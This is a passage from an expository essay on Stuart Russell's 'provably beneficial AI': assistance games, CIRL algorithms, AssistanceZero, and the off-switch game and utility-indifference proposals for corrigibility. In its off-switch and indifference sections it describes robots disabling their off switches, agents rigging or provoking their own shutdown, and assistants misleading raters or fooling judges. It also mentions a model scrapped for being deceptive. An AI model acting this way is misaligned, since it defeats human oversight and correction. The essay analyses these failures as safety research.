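Russell was soon less tentative in public. In *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), a TED talk filmed that April, he presented the theorem he had wanted as one he now had. He told the audience that a robot designed along these lines "is provably beneficial to the human", and called the result a first step. In 2019, another set of his slides titled *Provably Beneficial AI* put "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial" beside a diagram of the off-switch game. He defined beneficial machines as those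 whose actions can be expected to achieve our objectives, and concluded that provably beneficial AI "is possible and desirable".

None of this contradicts the 2017 definition. The off-switch game is one choice of F, and the theorem about it is an instance of what he wanted. But the game contains only one decision and a human who judges it correctly. Someone who heard "provably beneficial" applied both to this game and to the future of AI could easily think the proof covered much more than it did.

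### The template in *Human Compatible*

In a few pages on mathematical guarantees in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell described the type of theorem that researchers would eventually like to prove. The theorem would assume a machine whose components are connected to each other and to the environment in a stated way. Each component would have its own learning algorithm, which optimises its own internal reward. Given these and a few further conditions, the theorem would show that the machine's behaviour is very likely to be almost as valuable to humans as the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could achieve.

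One could write this as V ≥ V* − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. V is the value for humans of what the machine does, V* is the most that any machine with those capabilities could achieve, and ε and δ are small numbers. The "probably approximately aligned" theorems on Russell's 2015 slides have the same form. Russell thought that "very probably" and "very close" were usually the best one could hope for from machines that learn. How small ε and δ must be depends on the use. With δ at one in a million, a billion household robots would include about a thousand for which the guarantee failed. For a single machine that ran the world's power grids, both ε and δ would need much closer attention.

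The comparison is with equally capable machines because nobody can demand perfect behaviour. Russell had explained to Quanta Magazine in 2015 that travelling to a conference to give a talk takes roughly 1.3 billion physical actions, and no machine could choose the best sequence by looking that far ahead. A perfectly rational chess program would play only moves that guarantee checkmate, but real programs look a dozen moves ahead and estimate which move is best.

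This theorem would be much stronger than the one on the 2017 slides. A robot that does nothing leaves its owner no worse off, but it does far less for her than its hardware allows. Doing nothing is always an available behaviour, so a machine that satisfies the template will very probably leave her no more than ε worse off than if she had no machine. The template is also about a design, with named parts and learning algorithms, whereas the off-switch theorem is about an ideal player. The template is therefore closer to what Yudkowsky wanted to verify, although its conclusion is still about value to humans. Russell wanted the theorem to hold however intelligent the components became.

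He wrote that researchers were a long way from proving any such theorem for really intelligent machines operating in the real world. He also warned that a proof from false axioms is a proof about an imaginary world. Engineers manage this risk by checking how much their simplifications matter. For example, they may treat a steel beam as perfectly rigid, calculate the forces on it, and confirm that those forces would bend a real beam only slightly. They remove unrealistic assumptions until they trust the rest, then test the result, though a test in one setting doesn't prove that the system will work in another.

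Russell also compared a weakness of such theorems to the attacks on encryption that measure a computer's power use. The theorems usually assume that the machine's program is separate from the physical world it acts on. But a real program runs on hardware that the machine might be able to change, so the question about the robot arm and the game console was still open four years later.

### Was this MIRI's project under a new name?

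The two groups agreed on what the problem was. The third edition of Russell's textbook, from 2009, cited Yudkowsky and discussed Friendly AI. In the 2014 Edge discussion, Russell complained that many contributors were ignoring the serious arguments of Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others. MIRI (2014) made much the same complaint in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* and suggested that some participants had not had time to read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

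They were also on good terms. The day after Russell presented "Provably *beneficial* AI" in Puerto Rico, Yudkowsky sat on a panel at the same conference on whether "friendly AI" was possible. Russell spoke at MIRI's colloquium the following year. His January 2017 slides listed MIRI and several other organisations beneath CHAI's aim of reorienting AI research towards provably beneficial systems.

From 2015 to 2016, Russell kept his own phrase, "provably beneficial", but changed what he hoped to prove. That is nearly the opposite of rebranding, which would have meant keeping MIRI's theorem and changing its name. The charge of rebranding is strongest against the January 2015 slides, which emphasize self-modification and the persistence of goals. Even there, "goal integrity" may have come from Omohundro, whose arguments both groups used, and inverse reinforcement learning had no part in Yudkowsky's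 proposed proof. The charge is weaker still after 2016. A better criticism is that Russell stopped asking whether a machine can change its goals before he had answered the question, but kept a phrase that suggests he had answered it.

### Red lines and certificates

CHAI still uses the phrase to state its official aim. Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) gave the center's objective as reorienting AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", and CHAI's website had the same wording in 2026. The call for posters for CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) listed "Provably beneficial AI" first among fifteen topics. It listed assistance games and formal verification separately, so CHAI seems to use the phrase for more than either.

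Russell's use of the phrase has widened too. In his July 2024 talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (Russell 2024), he said that provably beneficial systems need "formal mathematical guarantees" and a good deal of apparatus around them. He now asked which mathematical problem a machine could solve, however well, with people guaranteed to be happy with the result. His candidate was assistance games, and he thought that "under certain assumptions we can prove" that people will be happy with the result. But he was not ready to tell anyone to replace ChatGPT with an assistance-game solver.

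He then proposed a different kind of proof. He argued that "safe" is too general to define, so regulators should draw red lines around obviously unsafe behavior and require developers to prove that their systems will not cross them. His examples were copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers and advising terrorists on biological weapons. Hardware could enforce the rule through *proof-carrying code*, a technique from the 1990s. The developer supplies a proof with the software, and the computer checks it before running anything, which is usually far easier than finding a proof.

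Such a proof would be about actual software, as the seL4 proof is, and would establish a much narrower property than benefit, so it is more realistic for some red lines than for others. A rule against unauthorised copying might translate into conditions on what a program does with its own files. But a rule against helping terrorists requires a definition of help, and whether an answer about viruses counts as help depends on who is asking and what they already know.

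Russell also said in 2024 that if developers do their job right, "we don't have to do any testing", because the systems will be safe by construction. This goes too far, since the seL4 developers still test, and Russell himself describes engineers in *Human Compatible* testing their systems once they trust their assumptions.

By October 2026 Russell was asking for tests again. OpenAI had just scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after results showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he called for compulsory state certification of AI models before release, and compared them to passenger aircraft, which may not fly without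 lengthy trials and a safety certificate. He also said he regretted introducing the term "alignment" in 2014, because it had led people to think that the only solution was a machine that knows exactly what humans want, which he considered unattainable.

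## The assistance game: definition, optimal play and algorithms

The three principles Russell presented in 2016 have a mathematical counterpart from the same year. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and researchers now usually call it an assistance game.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) addresses two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that the robot adopts the reward it infers as its own, so a robot that learns from watching its owner every morning that coffee is rewarding will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the human's reward the robot's permanent objective. The second, more fundamental fault is that the method assumes the owner behaves as she would if no robot were watching. It therefore can't account for her explaining the steps, showing the robot where she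 keeps the backup coffee, or letting it try and fail. CIRL makes her a player in the game, so she can choose her actions partly to teach the robot.

### The definition

The game has two players, a human and a robot, and the following parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in, such as the possible arrangements of a kitchen. Both players see the current state, s.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
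- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the next state is s′, given the present state and both actions.
- Θ, the set of possible preferences. One member of it, θ, is the human's actual preference. She knows it, the robot does not, and it stays the same throughout the game.
- r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward at each step. Both players receive this same number.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior over starting states and preferences, which both players know.
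- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now.

Play starts with a random draw of s₀ and θ from P₀. At each step both players choose an action, collect the reward and see what the other did, and T determines where the world goes next. The human's policy, πᴴ, can depend on θ and on everything that has happened so far. The robot's policy, πᴿ, can depend only on what has happened. The value of a pair of policies is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

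J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The optimal joint policy is the pair with the highest J.

### Why the human is better off

Write π⁰ for the policy the human would follow if she had no robot. Suppose also that the robot can do nothing at every step, and that the world then unfolds exactly as it would without a robot. The pair (π⁰, do nothing) is one of the pairs the two could play, and its value is what she gets alone. The optimal pair is at least as good as every other pair, so

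max J(πᴴ, πᴿ) ≥ J(π⁰, do nothing) = her value alone.

This is the basic sense in which the robot is provably beneficial, and nearly all of it follows from the definition. The game gives the robot the human's payoff, and the maximum of a set is at least as large as any member. The proof doesn't rely on learning, and would hold even if Θ had a single member and the robot knew the human's preference from the start.

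That is compatible with Russell's view that uncertainty is crucial to provable benefit. If designers could write down the true θ, a machine with that fixed objective would be beneficial too. Russell's premise is that they can't, so they should instead give the machine a set of possibilities that contains the true θ. Uncertainty therefore makes it more plausible to assume that the machine has the human's payoff, and the inequality follows from that assumption.

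The inequality still requires that the reward measure what matters to the human, that the averages use the right prior, and that both players play the optimal pair. Doing nothing must also be harmless, which it is not if the human has come to rely on the robot or has had to rearrange her house for it. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average over possible preferences.

The condition that the human plays optimally can be relaxed, as long as the robot knows how she behaves. Suppose she follows any fixed policy, however clumsy, and the robot plays its best response, meaning the policy that maximises J given hers. The same argument shows that this is at least as good for her as following the same policy with an idle robot. Most of the algorithms that people have built are designed for this weaker target.

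The three theorems in the 2016 paper are about how to compute optimal play and what it looks like. The most interesting one is that a human who does her own part of the job as well as possible may be playing the game badly.

### Paperclips and staples

The proof of that theorem is an example about office supplies, which Russell retells in *Human Compatible*. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees what she made, and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

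Working alone, she makes two of whichever item she values more. That item is worth 0.75 on average, so she can expect 1.5.

If she does the same with the robot watching and makes two paperclips, the robot learns that θ is above one half, and its mean estimate of θ rises to 0.75. Another of the paper's theorems establishes that only this mean matters to the robot's choice, because it will get no more evidence. Ninety paperclips have an expected value of 67.5, and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes paperclips. Her two paperclips add an expected 1.5, for an expected total of 69.0.

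She can do a little better by making one of each to signal that she has no strong preference. If she makes two paperclips and the robot makes 90 more, the total is worth 92θ to her, and the same numbers of staples are worth 92(1 − θ). If she makes one of each and the robot makes 50 of each, the total is worth 1 + 50 = 51 whatever θ is. So she should make one of each when 92θ and 92(1 − θ) are both below 51, which means θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. At θ = 0.49, for example, making one of each instead of two staples lowers the value of her own output by 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's from 45.9 to 50.

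| Human | Robot | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | None | 1.50 |
| Makes two of her favourite | Ignores her and makes 50 of each | 51.50 |
| Makes two of her favourite | Makes 90 of the same item | 69.00 |
| Signals when she is nearly indifferent | Follows her signal | 69.27 |
| Makes two of her favourite | Knows θ already | 69.28 |

The book's figures are correct, and they show that teaching has little effect here. It adds 0.27 on average, because it changes the outcome in only 11 percent of cases and never adds more than 5 in any one case. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the robot's much larger output and from what it infers from an ordinary choice. Still, with only three possible signals, the pair come within 0.01 of what they could achieve if the robot knew θ.

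Instructive demonstrations can help a robot more when it has more to learn. In the paper's simulations, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid with several rewarding areas, and the robot then navigated on its own from a random starting point. An expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. An instructive one also visited the second-best area. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the instructive demonstrations led to significantly lower regret. Because the humans were simulated, the result shows what good teaching could achieve, not whether people teach this way.

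The two players could also adopt a perverse code in which two staples mean "make paperclips". The best version of that code averages 68.3, and neither player can gain by abandoning it alone. If the robot uses the perverse code while the human makes what she likes, the robot produces 90 of the wrong item and the average falls to 24, which is worse than if it had ignored her. That is still more than the 1.5 she would average without the robot, but only because unwanted items do no harm in this game.

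Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their optimal pair is the best the players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, and they call programming both players "clearly infeasible in reality". Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's first author, made the point again in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, saying that a designer does not control a person's policy because biology, training and upbringing limit it.

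### Turning two players into one

Finding the best pair of policies looks much harder than finding the best policy for one agent, since each player's best action depends on how the other will interpret it. Problems in which several agents cooperate with different information are among the hardest in planning, and the known methods for the general case take doubly exponential time. The assistance game is easier than the general case because only one player has private information, and that information never changes.

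Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this by imagining a coordinator who sees everything that both players see but does not know θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "lift the teapot if you want tea, and otherwise leave it". The human applies the rule to her own preference. The coordinator sees what she does and, knowing the rule, updates the probabilities of the values of θ.

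The coordinator then faces a POMDP, the single-agent problem with hidden information described at the start. Each hidden state is a pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states. Any pair of policies in the game corresponds to a coordinator policy with the same value, and solving the POMDP gives an optimal joint policy. It follows that some optimal pair of policies uses only the current state and the robot's current belief about θ.

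The drawback is that the coordinator has many choices at each step. A rule assigns one human action to each possible preference, so there are |Aᴴ| raised to the power |Θ| rules, and the coordinator can pair each rule with any robot action. With three human actions, there are nine rules for two preferences and about 3.5 billion for 20.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this obstacle. A planner evaluating a plan for the robot already has the robot's response to everything the human might do, so it can calculate her best action for each θ directly and skip all the other rules. They proved that the resulting plan is still optimal. In a cooking game with three possible recipes, the older exact method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. The older method ran out of memory with four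 recipes, while the new one solved the game with six in a third of a second.

In these solutions, the human signalled which dish she wanted, although no one had programmed her to. If she wanted soup, she started with tomatoes, which the sandwich did not need. If she wanted a sandwich, she did nothing on her first turn, because any ingredient she picked might have misled the robot. The method also allows for a human who makes mistakes, provided that her choices depend in a known way on how good each option is. However, pairs succeeded much less often when the assumptions about her behaviour were wrong. They made the right dish more than 90 percent of the time when the simulated human taught, but only about 70 percent when she was rational and did not teach, and about 40 percent when she was neither rational nor teaching.

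### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Six recipes cover only a small part of what people might want. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a much larger game, in which an assistant helps a player build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft. The player has a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. This allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20. The pair gains one point for each correct change to a block and loses one for each incorrect change.

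The researchers fixed a model of the human player and searched for the assistant's best response to it, rather than for the optimal joint policy. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed to find even this best response. Early in training, most of what the assistant built was wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing.

One attempted fix was to reward the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. This helped slightly, but even this small change to the shared payoff removes the reason to expect the assistant to be beneficial. According to a footnote, the modified method no longer solves the assistance game and "could be dangerous", because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

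The AssistanceZero algorithm separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the human will do next. A tree search then uses those predictions to look ahead. DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same kind of search for chess and Go.

The human model also mattered. Simulated players that built as efficiently as possible predicted real people badly. Models trained to imitate 18 recorded sessions by five people predicted real people well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best compromise combined imitation with planning. That model needed 245 building actions per house when it worked alone and 179 when AssistanceZero helped. With AssistanceZero, it also finished slightly more of the house, about a quarter of which the assistant placed. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert, much as companies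 fine-tune language models on written examples, reduced the count only to 241.

Human participants then tested the assistants by building the same house alone and with different helpers. AssistanceZero significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They particularly liked that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed similar ones.

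This is good evidence that the game is a workable way to train an assistant. The result compares building with the assistant to building alone, as the inequality does, but the inequality does not guarantee it. The inequality applies to an exact best response, and the failed assistant shows that an approximate one can be useless. The setting also has features that are scarce elsewhere: a blueprint specifies the goal completely, the score can be computed from it, and the test houses resemble the training houses.

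### Resolving the goal in one step

Another approach is to find cases where the game is easy to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) does this with a block-building task. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the person moving first. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top.

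Suppose the robot gives the first shape a probability of 20 percent and assumes that the person acts as she would alone. If she wants the first shape, she will always put her block at the side. If she wants the second, the side and the top are equally good, so she will choose the side half the time. Seeing a block at the side therefore raises the robot's probability for the first shape to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. The robot still considers the second shape more likely, so it puts its block on top. If she starts on top instead, it concludes that she wants the second shape. A person who wants the first shape therefore cannot get it, however rational the robot assumes she is.

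The solution is to add one round of reasoning about communication:

1. Calculate what the person would do alone.
2. Calculate how a robot that took this at face value would respond, allowing it some random error.
3. Calculate what a person who anticipated that response would do.
4. Have the real robot interpret her action on the assumption that she reasoned this way.

A person who wants the second shape now has a slight reason to start on top, where the robot can't misread her. So as soon as the robot sees a block at the side, it becomes certain that the person wants the first shape. Without the random error in the second step, the two openings would be equally good for someone who wants the second shape, and the signal might never emerge.

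Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round gives an optimal pair for the whole game if every goal has its own best signals and sending them does not reduce the reward. Checking these conditions takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions, which is fast enough to do during play. The paperclip game fails both conditions, since θ has infinitely many values and signalling indifference reduces the human's output.

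By "corrigible" they mean that the person can steer the robot to any of the listed goals from any prior that rules none of them out. That is narrower than accepting correction and shutdown in general. It also depends on the person choosing actions that signal her goal. If she acts as she would alone, half of those who want the second shape will start at the side and get the wrong one. The paper scores a completed shape as 2, so the robot that looks for signals then averages 1.2, while the robot that takes her actions at face value averages 1.6. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot that responds more to people's actions gives them more control even when its model of them is imperfect. This is true for the person who wanted the first shape, who otherwise had no control, but it leaves the others worse off.

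### Guarantees for players who have to learn

All these methods start with a description of how the human behaves. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, July 2026) examines what two players can guarantee if they have to work out a code as they play. It gives the first efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games with a proof of their performance.

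This game has T rounds. In each round the human sees her current preference, which may differ from the last one, and acts. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1, and only what they have learned carries over to the next round.

The measure of success is *assistance regret*, which is a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned over all T rounds, minus what the players actually earned. If this regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the players earn at least α times as much as the best fixed pair.

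The algorithms achieve this for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. Checking every pair of policies would be impractical, since ten preferences and ten actions for each player already give 10²⁰ pairs. But once the assistant's response to each human action is fixed, the human's best choice is easy to find, so the algorithms only need to search over the assistant's responses. Each response adds an option for the human, and an extra option is worth less when she already has many. This property is called submodularity, and there are efficient methods for approximately maximising functions that have it.

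The players must also coordinate without a central controller. The human's algorithm uses her past preferences to compute a plan for both players and carries out her half, changing the plan as rarely as possible. The assistant's algorithm, which needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it has earned, tries out responses and adapts quickly when the plan changes. Regret then grows roughly as T^(3/4), so reducing the average shortfall tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a codebook that lets the human announce a new plan through a sequence of actions, regret grows roughly as √T, and the same reduction takes about 100 times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on √T growth, except by logarithmic factors.

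### Why 63 percent

The fraction comes from the maximum coverage problem, in which one must pick k sets from a collection of overlapping sets to cover as many elements as possible. In the kitchen example, the assistant can choose from many breakfast trays, each of which suits some of the owner's moods, and the owner has k signals. Deciding which tray each signal should bring is the same as choosing k trays to cover as many moods as possible.

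Suppose some set of k trays would cover every mood. An assistant that doesn't know which trays those are can pick one at a time, always taking the tray that suits the most uncovered moods. The ideal k trays together cover all the remaining moods, so at least one of them covers at least 1/k of what remains, and the assistant's pick covers at least as many. After k picks, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the moods are left, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37 percent. In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

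Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this translation to show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in assistance games, unless efficient randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The limit applies even if one planner controls both players, so it does not come from poor communication between them. This is a worst-case result, so an algorithm may do much better in a typical game.

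The result matters because the idea of benefit introduced earlier relied on exact optimal play. Suppose the best pair would earn 0.9 per round and the human alone would earn 0.7. Sixty-three percent of 0.9 is 0.57, so the theorem allows the players to earn less than she would have earned alone. It guarantees that she is better off only if the best pair would earn at least 1.58 times what she would earn by herself. Measuring rewards from the human-alone level, so that zero means "no better than without a machine", does not solve this, because some rewards would then be negative and the theorem requires nonnegative rewards.

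Two further assumptions limit the theorem. The first is that the assistant sees the true reward after every round. In the original game, the assistant learns about θ from what the human does, and the reason for having the game is that what people value is hard to measure. A customer's rating is only a report of the reward, which the customer may get wrong and the assistant may be able to influence.

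The sequence of preferences is also fixed before play begins, so preferences can change from round to round but not in response to what the players do. A counterexample proves that some such restriction is necessary. It has ten preferences and nine signals, and the reward is 1 when the assistant identifies the preference and 0 otherwise. Some fixed pair of policies will succeed in at least 90 percent of rounds. If an adversary can choose each preference after studying the players' past behaviour, it can hold them to 50 percent, which is less than even 63 percent of that 90 percent. People don't choose their tastes to defeat their assistants, but an assistant that recommends music or news will change what its users like, and the theorem does not cover this feedback.

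The theorem also counts a disaster as only one bad round out of T. Rewards are never negative and damage doesn't carry over between rounds, so an assistant can learn by making mistakes. But a robot that burns down a house can't apply the lesson in the next round, because the house is gone. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave the original game, a long interaction under one fixed preference, for future work.

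### How language-model assistants differ

The assistants that most people use are language models, and their developers do not train them to solve assistance games. Developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the assistant learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The human supplies judgments but is not a player with her own policy. Laidlaw and colleagues list two consequences. First, the assistant can gain by misleading raters, whereas in an assistance game the payoff depends on θ, so a person's mistaken approval does not increase it. Second, scoring single responses gives the assistant little reason to ask a question whose benefit would come several turns later.

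A more basic difference is that this training specifies no set Θ and no prior over it. A language model may ask sensible questions and change course when a user objects, and it may have learned something that works like a belief about what the user wants. But nobody has shown that it plays like the ideal player in the theorems, so its makers have to rely on testing.

To close the gap, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating each message as a move and using written task descriptions as the possible values of θ. One language model would play the user, and another, which could see the task, would judge whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests hidden from the user, so that the assistant would gain by finding bugs the user had missed. The assistant would no longer be rewarded for fooling the user, but it would still be rewarded for fooling the judge,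 because the judge's verdict replaces the human's actual payoff.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) models a conversation as an assistance game. It represents the user's possible intentions as sentences in ordinary language, and the assistant plans its questions and actions using a fixed model of how users answer. For realism, the benchmarks give the assistant a model that differs from the simulated user it faces. This is a fairer test than giving it a perfect model, but it means the inequality about best responses no longer applies.

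Hadfield-Menell told Filan in 2021 that assistance games are "first and foremost" a tool for analysis, and that building a current system as the solution to one would not by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. His reason was that methods for tracking uncertainty about human goals were not good enough for a system capable of posing that threat.

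## The off-switch theorem

The off-switch game is an assistance game reduced to a single decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed it to find out when a machine that serves a human has a reason to leave its off switch working. They compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an abstract model of many more complicated situations. At the extreme, they suggest, the two players in the off-switch game could represent the human race and all its AI systems.

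### Three moves

The robot is considering one action, such as booking a hotel room. Call the value of that action to the human U. She knows whether she wants the action but can't write down her utility function for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over the possible values of U. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act without giving the human a chance to intervene, for example by disabling the switch first. The payoff is U.
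- Switch itself off. The payoff is 0.
- Tell the human what it intends to do and wait. If she lets it go ahead, the payoff is U. If she switches it off, the payoff is 0.

A negative U means that the human would be better off if the robot did nothing.

A rational human lets the robot go ahead if U is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise. Waiting therefore yields U if the robot goes ahead and 0 if it is switched off, which is max(U, 0).

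### Why waiting is never worse

Waiting is as good as acting if the action is good, and as good as switching off if the action is bad. It matches the better alternative in each case, so the robot never loses by waiting, whatever U turns out to be. This is the first half of Theorem 1 in *The Off-Switch Game*. The second half is that waiting is strictly the best choice, on average, if the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

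The size of the incentive depends on two quantities. Let G be the expected gain, which is the probability that the action is good times its average value when it is good. Let L be the expected loss, which is the probability that the action is bad times the average harm when it is bad. Acting is worth G − L, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth G, because the human blocks all the losses and none of the gains. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the difference between waiting and the better of the other two options:

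Δ = G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L)

Waiting is better than acting by L, the harm it prevents, and better than switching off by G, the benefit it makes possible. The robot would otherwise choose the better of those two options, so its incentive to wait is the smaller of L and G.

In Russell's example in *Human Compatible*, a robot called Robbie is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman called Harriet. Robbie thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. There is a 60 percent chance that she would like the hotel, with an average benefit of 30, so G = 0.6 × 30 = 18. There is a 40 percent chance that she would not, with an average harm of 20, so L = 0.4 × 20 = 8. Waiting is worth 18, booking without asking is worth 10 and switching off is worth 0, so Robbie's incentive to wait is 18 − 10 = 8.

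The incentive shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) moves the range to between −10 and 90, so that the robot is 90 percent sure the booking is good. Booking is then worth 40 and waiting 40.5, so the incentive to wait is only half a point. The incentive also shrinks if the robot's belief follows a bell curve. With a mean of 10 and standard deviations of 20, 10 and 5, the incentive is about 4, 0.8 and 0.04 respectively.

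The direction of the incentive is much more robust than its size. A robot that greatly overestimates Harriet's love of expensive hotels will still ask her, as long as it assigns some probability to her disliking this one. If it assigns that zero probability, L is zero, waiting and acting have equal expected value, and the theorem doesn't determine which it will choose.

The second theorem on Russell's 2019 slides, that the robot is "provably beneficial", follows because a robot that waits never leaves Harriet worse off than a switched-off robot would, whatever her tastes. This is stronger than a guarantee about averages. If Robbie booked without asking, Harriet would gain 10 on average but be worse off in 40 percent of cases.

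### A machine that is certain

Suppose Robbie is certain that the hotel is worth exactly 10, and that Harriet rejects good proposals by mistake one time in a hundred. Waiting is worth 9.9 and booking is worth 10, so Robbie books. If Robbie is instead certain that the hotel is worth −10, and that Harriet approves bad proposals by mistake one time in a hundred, waiting is worth −0.1 and switching off is worth 0, so Robbie switches itself off.

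Corollary 1 generalises this. When the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. If U is positive, the incentive to wait is −U times the probability that she stops the action. If U is negative, it is U times the probability that she allows the action. The incentive is therefore negative unless she always chooses correctly, in which case it is zero. (The printed proof attaches its two expressions to the wrong cases, but the corollary is correct.) Even with a perfectly rational human, the robot is indifferent between waiting and bypassing her, so any small inconvenience in waiting would be enough for it to bypass her.

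The corollary concerns the robot's beliefs, which may be false. A robot that is wrongly certain Harriet wants the hotel will treat her refusal as a mistake. Russell sees this danger in giving a machine a fixed objective, and the mathematics supports him on this point.

Robbie can know Harriet's preferences and still be uncertain about U. For example, Robbie might know exactly what she likes in a hotel but not know that this one is next to a building site. If Harriet knows about the site, Robbie has the same reason to ask her as it would if it were unsure of her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point in reply to the suggestion that a machine with the correct utility function would not need an off switch.

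### Why a random switch gives no reason to wait

Suppose Harriet lets Robbie go ahead half the time, whether or not she would like the hotel. Waiting is then worth 5 and booking is worth 10, so Robbie does better by booking. If she lets Robbie go ahead with some other fixed probability p, waiting is worth p × (G − L). That amount lies between the value of switching off and the value of acting, so it never exceeds both.

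By the same calculation, uncertainty about its objective gives a robot no extra reason to leave itself exposed to lightning, because lightning doesn't strike more often when the robot is about to do something harmful. Harriet, however, is more likely to press the switch when U is negative. Uncertainty about the objective therefore produces deference only when the human's choices carry information about that objective.

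### The indifference approach

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes four ways to make a machine accept shutdown, one of which is uncertainty. Designers could also build a machine that can't learn that shutdown is possible, one that prefers to be shut down and so switches itself off as soon as it can do damage, or one that is indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analysed the indifference approach, which came from Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the paper.

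Designers could try giving shutdown a fixed value of its own. The coffee robot gave up 0.1 to remove a 5 percent chance of losing 10. If shutdown is worth less than 8 to it, it still disables the switch. If shutdown is worth well over 10, the robot has a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by behaving so badly that somebody presses the button. As manipulation becomes easier, the range of safe values narrows towards exactly 10. The right value also changes as the robot's prospects improve or worsen, so no fixed value will work.

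Soares and colleagues therefore studied a payment that adjusts itself. Their agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. It has a normal utility function, Uₙ, and a shutdown utility function, Uₛ, which rewards shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is Uₙ. If somebody does, its utility is Uₛ + f, where

f = E[Uₙ | not pressed] − E[Uₛ | pressed]

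with both averages calculated for the first action the agent has chosen. The correction f replaces what the agent expects from shutdown with what it would have expected from carrying on. The coffee robot now expects 10 if it leaves the switch alone and 9.9 if it disables it, so it leaves the switch alone. Soares and colleagues prove that their agent shuts down when the button is pressed, and that it will not sacrifice any normal utility to make a press more or less likely.

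They also prove that this is not enough. Before the button is pressed, the agent behaves exactly as if nobody will ever press it, so it won't give up anything, however small, to keep its shutdown mechanism working. For example, an agent that writes software for heavy construction machinery won't spend even a moment making the machinery stop on command.

The compensation can also reward strange behaviour. Suppose the agent will get 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of the unpressed case is 10. The agent receives the same amount as compensation after tails, so it builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its button might instead commit to doing something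 destructive after bad news, so that people will press the button for it.

Soares and colleagues model the press of the off switch as an event with some probability, and their agent does not take it as evidence that its goal is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore compare the indifference results to their own case in which the human acts at random. In the off-switch game, a press is evidence about U, so a robot whose objective is U does better by allowing it. That robot has an incentive to keep the switch working, which the indifferent agent lacks.

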